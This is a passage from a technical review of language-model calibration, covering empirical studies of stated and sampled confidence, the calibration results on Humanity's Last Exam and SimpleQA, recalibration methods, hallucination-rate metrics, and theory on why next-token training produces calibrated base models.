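Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (a set of science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The models wrote short free-text answers, and the researchers used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to check whether each one meant the same as the reference answer.

Tian and colleagues' best-known finding is that models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their own probabilities, often with about half the ECE. Most of these models' probabilities were not available, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times, grouping answers with the same meaning, and taking the share of the most common one. They were therefore comparing stated confidence with sampled confidence. Using 20 samples instead of ten did not meaningfully improve ChatGPT's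 calibration.

The estimate is weaker for Claude because the researchers used each closed model's default sampling settings, and Claude's default top-p of 0.7 discarded up to 30% of the probability. If Claude assigns a one-word answer a probability of 0.7, it gives that answer every time, and its sampled confidence is 100%.

These are the ECEs for three of the models:

| Model | Confidence signal | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
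|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT | Stated, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT | Stated, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4 | Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4 | Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | Agreement among ten samples | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
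| Claude 1 | Stated, one guess | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |
| Claude 1 | Stated, four guesses | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.372 |

Asking ChatGPT or GPT-4 for one answer and its probability halved the ECE only on TriviaQA. The large gains on the other two tests came from asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, and using the top one. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. In the models, this may mostly have lowered the stated probabilities, since a model that lists four guesses has to leave some probability for each. GPT-4's ECE on SciQ fell from 0.201 with one guess to 0.056 with four, but its confidences became slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

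The Brier scores are less favorable to stated confidence. On TriviaQA, after temperature scaling of both signals, GPT-4 scored 0.077 with sampled confidence and 0.084 with a single stated probability. For Claude 1 the scores were 0.117 and 0.160, so sampled confidence was clearly better, although its ECE was higher. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence was much better, with GPT-4 scoring 0.227 against 0.362 for sampled confidence. This makes sense, because a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in all ten samples. When the researchers asked for words such as "likely" instead of numbers, GPT-4 also used markedly less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other tests, so its wording partly reflected the risk of error on these questions.

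Stated confidence helped Llama-2-70B-Chat much less consistently, and in 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found it worse than token probability in open models. Llama-2-70B was the only model Tian and colleagues studied that had a public base version. Its token probabilities were generally worse calibrated after post-training, as in the GPT-4 chart. Tian and colleagues attribute this to RLHF, but the chat version had also been instruction-tuned.

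### Numbers between 80 and 100

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about stated confidence in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They used eight sets of questions, most requiring some reasoning, on subjects such as arithmetic, common sense, dates, law and ethics. The models mostly gave confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, whatever the question. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. Readers of dynomight's post raised the same worry about percentages that a model writes out.

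GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18 and GPT-3.5 had 0.377. GPT-4's average AUROC was only 0.627, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. GPT-4's ECE was much lower on TriviaQA, at 0.024, but that study used different questions and prompts, so the two results do not contradict each other.

The study also shows how a low ECE can be misleading. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it got 93.6% of the problems right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, even though its confidence scores gave users no way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

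Xiong and colleagues tried several ways to improve the models' confidence estimates. In one, they showed the model its answer in a new conversation and asked how likely it was to be correct, a text-only method similar to P(True). This gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4, while asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5. No prompt was best in every case, and the improvement was mostly in ECE.

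Sampling improved discrimination more. Measuring agreement among five reasoned answers per question raised GPT-3.5's average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730 and lowered its ECE from 0.250 to 0.187. On GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927. Wrong solutions to an arithmetic problem tend to end in different numbers, so disagreement is a good sign of error. In professional law, AUROC reached only 0.656, perhaps because a model that misremembers a rule will apply it the same way each time.

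The researchers also compared methods that do not use token probabilities with methods that do. Using them raised AUROC only from 0.522 to 0.605. Token probabilities apparently did not solve the problem, but both figures are so close to chance that the comparison provides little evidence about tasks where either signal works well.

### SimpleQA and a hundred answers per question

OpenAI returned to calibration in 2024, using signals that outsiders could also measure. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Question writers saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong.

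Wei and colleagues first asked the models for a best guess and their confidence in it as a percentage. Models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but every model's accuracy was well below its stated confidence. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the reasoning model o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini.

They then asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and plotted how often the most frequent answer was right against how often the model gave it. By this measure, o1-preview was roughly calibrated. When its most frequent answer appeared in about 60 of 100 runs, that answer was right about 60% of the time. For a reasoning model, this frequency reflects variation in the reasoning between runs, which the token probability of a final answer doesn't reflect.

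This is the most favourable calibration result for a closed assistant in the period, and it comes from o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Heavy post-training evidently does not rule out good sampled calibration. Without access to the base model, though, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether post-training improved or worsened o1-preview's calibration.

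The way Wei and colleagues counted answers may also have made the models look better calibrated. They grouped answers only if the text matched exactly, and about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. If a model writes "October 23, 2018" in 50 of 100 runs and "23 October 2018" in 30, its confidence counts as 50% instead of 80%. Splitting answers this way moves an overconfident model's points toward the diagonal. The prompt was the same each time, so the wording may not have varied much, but grouping by meaning would have been a stricter test.

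### Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely published calibration figures for closed models come from a benchmark better known for its difficulty. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, in subjects from category theory to Biblical Hebrew. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The calibration error resembles ECE but squares the gap in each bin before averaging, then takes the square root. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science proofs that uses the same measure, writes it as

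$$\mathrm{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}.$$

With the same bins, the root-mean-square calibration error is never smaller than the ECE, and it is larger whenever the gap between confidence and accuracy differs between bins. If half the answers fall in bins with a gap of 0.9 and the other half in bins with a gap of 0.1, the ECE is 0.50 and the root-mean-square error is 0.64.

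The first results, from early 2025, were dismal:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini, high effort (text-only questions) | 13.4 | 80 |

A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its calibration error. GPT-4o's error of 89% therefore means that its stated confidence averaged at most 92% and cannot have been far below that. It almost never answered these questions correctly, yet it was about as confident as the models in Xiong and colleagues' study were on school arithmetic.

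In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. This was evidently GPT-5, since a University of Sydney article (2026) gives the same accuracy for it. The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50%. On the Scale Labs leaderboard for the exam in late 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. Calibration errors ranged from 20% to 51% among models with an accuracy above 40%, and from 69% to 89% among those below 10%. The leaderboard listed an accuracy for one new entry, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but did not list its calibration error.

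Calibration error depends on more than accuracy. The second and third most accurate models got 46.50% and 46.44% of questions right, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%. The second most accurate model's average confidence was at most about 67%, so it had learned to state doubt on difficult questions. Two less accurate models, at 20.3% and 21.6%, had calibration errors of 34% and 72%.

### Why a hard test makes the error look extreme

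If a model states the same confidence *c* for every answer and has accuracy *a*, its ECE is the difference between *c* and *a*. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 on a test where it gets 90% right and 0.97 on one where it gets 3% right, even though it behaves the same way on both. An overconfident model can't have a large ECE on an easy test, because confidence can't exceed 100% and its accuracy is already close to that.

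Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, provide a real example. They tested the stated confidence of twelve models on SimpleQA, on medical exam questions (MedQA) and on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. These are the results for GPT-4o, with the highest average confidence that the accuracy and ECE allow:

| Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Average confidence, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
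| MedQA | 91.3 | 3.5 | 95 |
| SimpleQA | 21.4 | 70.5 | 92 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 73.8 | 86 |

GPT-4o's ECE was about 20 times as high on SimpleQA as on MedQA, yet its average confidence was probably similar on the two tests. It seems to state about 90% confidence in most situations, which happened to match its accuracy on MedQA. The difference in ECE therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o is calibrated about medicine but unaware of its limits elsewhere. Its nearly constant confidence is still a serious fault, since a useful confidence should fall when questions become harder. But an ECE of 0.7 on SimpleQA is not evidence that a model is worse calibrated than one with an ECE of 0.07 on MMLU.

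The way developers choose hard questions also raises measured calibration error. Submissions to Humanity's Last Exam went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed them. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Suppose a model answers 1,000 draft questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. If the organizers keep only the 200 it got wrong, its accuracy on the finished test is 0% and its calibration error is 80%.

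The effect is weaker for models that were not used to filter the questions, but different models make many of the same mistakes. Newer models share fewer mistakes with those of 2024, which may explain part of the improvement since the first results. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering lowers accuracy by design, but argue that models should still recognize that such questions are beyond them. This is reasonable for questions on specialist topics, which look difficult, but a model cannot detect that the filter removed similar questions it would have answered correctly.

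Errors in the answer key can also make calibration look worse. According to the wiki article on the benchmark, a July 2025 investigation by FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with high confidence is marked as confidently wrong. The benchmark's team partly replicated the finding, and the Center for AI Safety has since released a corrected version, HLE-Rolling.

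On less extreme questions, some recent models state useful confidences. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models and found the lowest Brier score, 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of answers right. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25%. A human tester got 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the tester could tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. One tester is too few to show how people in general compare with models.

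### Recalibrating stated confidence

If a model always states about 90% confidence, a developer can measure how often it is right at each stated level and replace the stated number with the measured accuracy. Wu and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to accuracy on a held-out validation set. The method never reverses the order of two confidences, but it can correct more complicated distortions than temperature scaling.

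On SimpleQA, the twelve models' raw ECEs ranged from 49% to 84%. The researchers recalibrated five of them, whose errors they summarize as typically 60–90%:

| Model | ECE before (%) | ECE after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 64.2 | 6.0 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 60.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4 | 84.1 | 1.8 |

Most of the gain for GPT-oss-120B appeared with small validation sets. Wu and colleagues note that the correction works only if the validation questions resemble those users will ask. A curve fitted on SimpleQA would lower GPT-4o's 90% confidence to about 20%, which would be far too low for medical exam questions.

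The study's own measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score, gives a less encouraging picture of the repaired confidences. It assumes a user who accepts an answer only if the model's confidence *s* is at least some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*), and declining to answer earns 0. With those payoffs, answering is worthwhile exactly when the true chance of being right is at least *t*. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives each answer a score of

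$$U(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores −1.40, and one with 99% confidence scores −3.62. Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had similar accuracy on SimpleQA and nearly the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%). But Llama 3.3 scored −2.97 and Mistral's model scored −1.26, because Llama 3.3 more often gave wrong answers with confidence near 100%.

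A model that never answers scores exactly 0. After recalibration, the five models scored between 0.000 and 0.026, so using their confidences was no longer worse than never answering, but it was barely better. Llama 3.3 got 19.4% of the questions right in the main test. It would have scored 0.020 by stating 19.4% for every answer, and it scored 0.024 with its recalibrated confidences. Nearly all the improvement could have come from knowing its average accuracy, which is the flat-confidence problem again.

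Asking for three guesses instead of one also helped, as it did in Tian and colleagues' experiments. It raised Llama 3.3's score from −2.97 to −0.25, while accuracy and the ranking of answers stayed about the same across the tested models. This supports the view that extra guesses mainly lower the confidence models state. Wu and colleagues did not test any Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 model, so recalibration might recover more information from the most capable assistants of 2026.

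### Declining to answer is a different skill

Some benchmarks measure whether a model answers at all when it doesn't know, and this is easy to confuse with calibration. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, calls its AA-Omniscience a knowledge and hallucination benchmark. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed anyway:

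$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

The hallucination rate formula does not include confidence, so a model could guess on every question, attach a perfectly accurate probability to each guess, and still have a hallucination rate of 100%. Kalai and colleagues distinguish calibration error from hallucination in the same way when discussing Humanity's Last Exam. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong. If all its answers are right, it never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration error.

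The SimpleQA results allow the same calculation for older models. GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions and got 60.8% wrong, for a rate of 98%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35.0% and got 36.1% wrong, for a rate of 51%. Claude 3 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 20%, but it declined three quarters of the questions and got only 5.7% right. A model can get a low rate by declining most questions, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

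The rate still varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. In November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*.

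These figures are evidence about when the models abstain. Two equally well-calibrated models could have very different rates if one answers whenever it has at least a 20% chance of being right and the other answers only when that chance is 90% or more. Developers can influence that threshold in post-training, for instance by rewarding or penalizing guesses. The rates therefore do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra (59%) fails to detect its own uncertainty or that Gemini 4 Argon (4%) would state accurate probabilities.

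### What the developers publish

Developers have the access needed to settle these questions, but the nine developer reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed in 2026 contain no calibration results, so none compares a base model's calibration with its assistant's. The review did not cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

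Their explanation is that reporting calibration never became a convention. Reports on open models such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 also omit it, so secrecy cannot be the whole reason. Measuring calibration requires only a confidence and a judgment of correctness for each answer, and most of the benchmarks in these reports already include a way to judge correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that leaderboards add a calibration column and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. The Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard already lists a calibration figure for most models, although it ranks them by accuracy.

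For an assistant, such a column should probably use stated confidence, since that is what users see. It would show whether they can rely on those numbers. To show what post-training changed, a developer would also have to publish the base model's result, measured the same way, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's token probabilities in 2023.

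## Why next-token training produces calibration: theory from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's chart showed that the GPT-4 base model was calibrated, but not why. Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, and developers don't correct its confidence during the process. Between 2023 and 2025, theorists developed an explanation. If a model is miscalibrated, some simple change to its probabilities would lower its loss, and long training on a huge body of text should make most of these changes. The argument is only partly proven and the rest is conjecture, but its main predictions held up when researchers tested dozens of open models.

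### A loss that is lowest at the true rate

The pre-training loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the cross-entropy loss, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose the training text contains many exam questions of a kind that the model can't tell apart, and the answer key says "B" for 60% of them. If the model gives "B" a probability of *v* and the only alternative the rest, its average loss is

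$$L(v) = -0.6\ln v - 0.4\ln(1-v).$$

When the answer is "B" 60% of the time, predicting "B" with probability *v* = 0.6 gives an expected loss of about 0.673 nats, and predicting it with probability 0.7 gives about 0.696. Predicting 0.99 gives 1.85, because the loss is then large whenever the answer isn't "B". The slope of the expected loss is zero only at *v* = 0.6, so training pushes the prediction toward the true rate from either side.

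Statisticians call a loss "proper" if predicting the true probability minimizes its expected value. The log loss used in next-token training and the squared error behind the Brier score are both proper, but a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right is not.

This argument shows only that a perfect predictor would be calibrated. No real model comes close to perfect, and a model may still be miscalibrated at the lowest loss it can reach. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Half the points in a dataset have label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the two groups overlap, from −1 to 1, every point has a 50% chance of having label 1.

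Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve to these points. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy rises steadily through the overlap and reaches about 79% at 0.9, where the true chance is still 50%. Predicting 50% for every point would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss, so minimizing a proper loss makes calibration worse in this case.

### No easy improvements left

Błasiok and colleagues found a weaker condition that guarantees calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when its expected loss can't be lowered by applying a function to its confidence, for instance one that changes every 0.8 to 0.7.

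If only 70% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right, changing 0.8 to 0.7 for those answers lowers the loss. If 80% are right, no other value would lower it, because the loss is proper. A model is therefore calibrated if relabeling its confidences can't lower its loss, even if it is inaccurate.

An approximate version covers real models, which are never perfectly calibrated. For squared loss, Błasiok and colleagues prove that the square of the calibration error is at most the amount by which the best gradual adjustment to the model's predictions could reduce the loss. If that adjustment would lower the loss by only 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. They measure calibration error with a smoothed relative of ECE that doesn't jump when a confidence moves from one bin to the next.

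Temperature scaling is one such adjustment. Anthropic's 2022 test fits the theory well, since a single temperature largely fixed the calibration of its RLHF models. Evidently, a simple adjustment could still reduce cross-entropy after preference training, which is unsurprising because preference training isn't designed to reduce it.

It is harder to prove that pre-training would leave no such reductions. Informally, a deep network could carry out a simple adjustment with a few extra layers, so it should learn the adjustment during ordinary training if it helps. Logistic regression fails in the example because it cannot make this kind of adjustment.

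*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives partial support. It starts from a known result about squared loss. If a simple rule's output correlates with a model's errors with strength *β*, then adding *β* times that output to the predictions lowers the loss by at least *β*². Suppose a model is 10 points overconfident on half of all questions and calibrated on the rest. A rule that identifies the overconfident half gives a *β* of 0.05, so the correction lowers the loss by at least 0.0025. The paper shows that a network with nearly the lowest loss possible for its size has little error left that such rules could correct. But the theorem assumes that training finds such a network, and nobody has proved that real training does.

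The theory also explains why the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident. A model is calibrated on new questions only if its loss on new data can't easily be lowered, but training lowers the loss on the training data. The two losses are almost the same for a base model trained about once on most of its text, but not for a classifier trained many times on a small dataset.

### Why a calibrated model produces false statements

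Kalai and Vempala (2024) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first posted in November 2023, that calibration and truthfulness conflict for some kinds of fact.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" considers "arbitrary" facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. Suppose that a body of text contains a million posts about such meals, and half a million of them describe a meal that no other post mentions. About half of future posts will then describe meals that are not in the text, according to a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The estimate is the share of the sample that appears exactly once.

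A calibrated model must therefore reserve about half of its probability for meals it has never seen. It cannot tell which unseen meals really happened, and there are vastly more plausible meals that didn't. Nearly all of the reserved probability goes to false statements, so the model makes up about half of the lunches it describes. In simplified form, the bound is

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}.$$

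The small terms shrink as the amount of text grows and as plausible falsehoods outnumber facts. "Calibration" here means that the statements a model generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text. OpenAI's chart instead measured how well confidence matched accuracy.

The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are about equally plausible. The last assumption is the most restrictive. It fails, for example, if people mostly eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn their habits and guess correctly. The bound also doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules. It doesn't explain why models invent references to papers, since most papers are mentioned many times on the web. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity could cause those errors.

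*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miao and Kearns, tested the bound. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), changing the novelty of the training data in Miao and Kearns's simulations changed the rate of false statements as the bound predicts. The exact relationship varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so the bound is better read as a minimum rate than as an exact prediction. Miao and Kearns also reduced false statements by deliberately miscalibrating models so that they concentrated probability on facts they had learned well.

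Kalai and Vempala present the GPT-4 chart as consistent with a trade-off between truthfulness and calibration, but they note that it measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their bound. Under the bound, a model that makes fewer false statements than the floor must be miscalibrated, but a miscalibrated model can make any number of false statements. The chart and the bound therefore don't establish that making the GPT-4 assistant more truthful caused its miscalibration.

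### Miscalibration as the slope of the loss

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They replaced the miscalibration term with a simpler quantity, *δ*, and showed why pre-training should make it small.

Take questions about birthdays, each with 364 wrong dates. Let *A* be the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. Then *δ* is the difference between how often the model's own answers fall in *A* and how often the answers in real text do:

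$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|.$$

Anyone with the model and some of its training text can estimate this by sampling from both. Now multiply the model's probability for every answer in *A* by a number *s*, then rescale everything so that the probabilities sum to 1. The average loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 - \hat{p}(A) + s\,\hat{p}(A)\bigr).$$

The slope of this curve at *s* = 1, where the model is unchanged, is *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), which equals *δ* up to sign. If *δ* isn't zero, the model could lower the loss by scaling the probabilities of the answers in *A* up or down. For example, if 90% of the model's answers fall in *A* but only 80% of those in real text do, multiplying the probabilities in *A* by about 0.44 and renormalizing corrects the share and lowers the loss by 0.044 nats per answer. Any network flexible enough to make roughly this change should have made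 it during pre-training.

A small *δ* is a much weaker property than a small ECE because it compares the model with real text at only one threshold. For example, a model that gives every answer the same probability has a *δ* of zero. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't explain how GPT-4's base model got an ECE of 0.007, which requires confidence to match accuracy at every level.

When *δ* is small, the minimum error rate is again close to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The theorem guarantees this only for large datasets. With 100 million examples and a *δ* of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%, but with 10,000 examples the correction terms are so large that the theorem no longer guarantees any errors.

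A model can make these errors without being overconfident. If it has never seen someone's birthday, it could give each date a probability of 1/365. Its answer would almost always be wrong, but its confidence of about 0.3% would match its accuracy, and anyone who could see that number would know not to trust the answer.

Saying "I don't know" avoids the error but raises *δ*. Suppose 20% of birthday questions are about people the model has never read about, and the training text always gives a date. A model that declines those questions has a *δ* of about 0.20 because it departs from the text, but its confidence in the dates it does give could still be perfectly accurate. In this theory, a "miscalibrated" model is one that differs from its training text in a particular way, and that difference can be useful to the user.

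Kalai and colleagues reject the view that false statements are inevitable for all language models. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never make a false statement. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds that recurring patterns such as grammar, unlike one-off details, don't produce unavoidable errors.

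### From tokens to meanings

We can't learn much about answers written in ordinary sentences from *δ* or next-token calibration. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produce gibberish.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) at Apple asked when calibration should carry over to the meaning of an answer. They studied semantic calibration, which groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its texts, and the model's confidence is the probability of its most probable group.

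Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every text in the largest group by 0.643, then rescaling, lowers its confidence to 60%. This reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per question, the same amount as in the exam example above.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain type can lower its loss. Such an adjustment raises or lowers the probability of the largest group of answers by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping answers, including ways unrelated to meaning.

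Training might still fail to find the adjustment. An image classifier outputs its confidence directly, so a small change at the end of the network can correct it. A language model never outputs its confidence in "Paris" as a whole, and it has to start adjusting with the first token. The new probability of each token is proportional to

$$p(\text{token}) \times \bigl[1 + (m - 1)\,g\bigr],$$

where *m* is the multiplier for the group (0.643 in the example) and *g* is the chance that an answer beginning this way will end up in the largest group. If the first token is "Paris", *g* is about 1 and the token's probability is multiplied by 0.643. If it is "Rome", *g* is about 0 and the multiplier is 1. If it is "It", which could lead to either city, *g* might be 0.7 and the multiplier 0.75.

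The model can make the adjustment easily if it can work out *g*. The theory's central condition is therefore that the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts generating one. It doesn't need to be able to identify the correct answer.

Two steps in the argument are theorems, and the others are not:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its loss | Theorem, with an approximate version for imperfect calibration |
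| If the model can work out *g*, a small addition to the network can make the adjustment | Theorem |
| If a small addition can make the adjustment, training can learn it | Conjecture |
| Pre-training leaves no easily learned adjustment unused | Conjecture, with a proof of a weaker statement |
| What holds for the pre-training text as a whole also holds for each test | Assumption |

The assumption about test sets matters because models are pre-trained on much more than trivia questions. Nakkiran and colleagues think it is reasonable for tests that resemble a fair amount of ordinary text, but they don't expect it to hold for TruthfulQA. Anthropic's good result on that test may be due to the lettered format, since seeing the correct answer among the options could make a misconception less tempting.

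The theory covers only a model's confidence in its top answer. Getting the probability of every possible answer right would require far more complicated adjustments, which a model is unlikely to learn in training. The theory also doesn't cover confidence that a model writes out as a percentage, so it doesn't answer the question that troubled readers of dynomight's post.

### The test on open models

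The theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it answers directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training or reinforcement learning, or when a model reasons at length before answering, but finding calibration in those cases would not refute it. A base model that was miscalibrated even though it could predict its own answers would be strong evidence against the theory.

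Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families (Gemma is written as "Gemini" in the paper). The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They were tested on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder, mostly competition-level OpenMathInstruct-2.

For each question, the researchers put five solved examples in the prompt and sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1. The examples showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, on the mathematical tests, with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought). In most of the mathematical settings, the researchers grouped answers by comparing the final numbers or expressions. In the other settings, they used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant to extract short answers and, for factual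 questions, to identify which ones agreed. They used up to 10,000 questions per test and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. This similarity is good evidence for the theory, because a sentence can begin in many ways that don't yet reveal the answer. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for instance, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 across both styles.

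GPT-4o's stated confidence had an ECE of about 0.7 on SimpleQA, but much weaker base models were calibrated on the same test when confidence was measured by how often their sampled answers agreed. When they didn't know an answer, their samples varied a lot, so their confidence was low. These results differ in the kind of confidence measured as well as the kind of model, and SimpleQA's questions were filtered in a way that counted against OpenAI's models in particular. Still, the base models' results show that a very hard test doesn't have to produce a large calibration error.

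Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Some of their calibration errors are large enough to suggest a possible problem with the test. The assistant versions of the same three Qwen3 models had errors as high as 0.95 on OpenMathInstruct-2, which requires a model to be almost certain of its answers and wrong about 95% of the time. An assistant trained to reason through mathematics may have failed because it had to answer without working through the problem.

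The experiments also have a weakness in their base models. Qwen2's pre-training included instruction data, and the pre-training of the Qwen base models tested may have too. Their good calibration is consistent with the theory, which covers any training with the next-token loss, but it doesn't clearly show the effect of training on ordinary text alone.

### Can the model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the central condition of their theory. They collected 50 answers to every GSM8K question from each of five Qwen2.5 base models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each model so that it would produce the same spread of final answers immediately after reading the question. They used its performance on 2,000 new questions to measure how easily the model could predict its own answers.

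This method is similar to how Anthropic trained P(IK) in 2022, except that nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong. If the theory is correct, a researcher could use the method to predict whether a model is calibrated on a set of questions without an answer key.

The experiment tested five models with three styles of answer, giving 15 results. Models were well calibrated when they could predict their own answers and poorly calibrated when they couldn't. However, all the poor results came from step-by-step reasoning, except for the smallest model's full-sentence answers. The correlation therefore mostly reflects a difference between reasoning step by step and answering directly, and that difference could have other causes. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are better evidence that prediction and calibration are linked, because the model did badly at both without step-by-step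 reasoning. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it is one case on one test.

### Step-by-step reasoning

When base models reasoned step by step on the mathematical tests, their calibration became much worse. For the three Qwen3 base models on OpenMathInstruct-2, calibration error rose to between 0.20 and 0.23. This was because they were underconfident, whereas most instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

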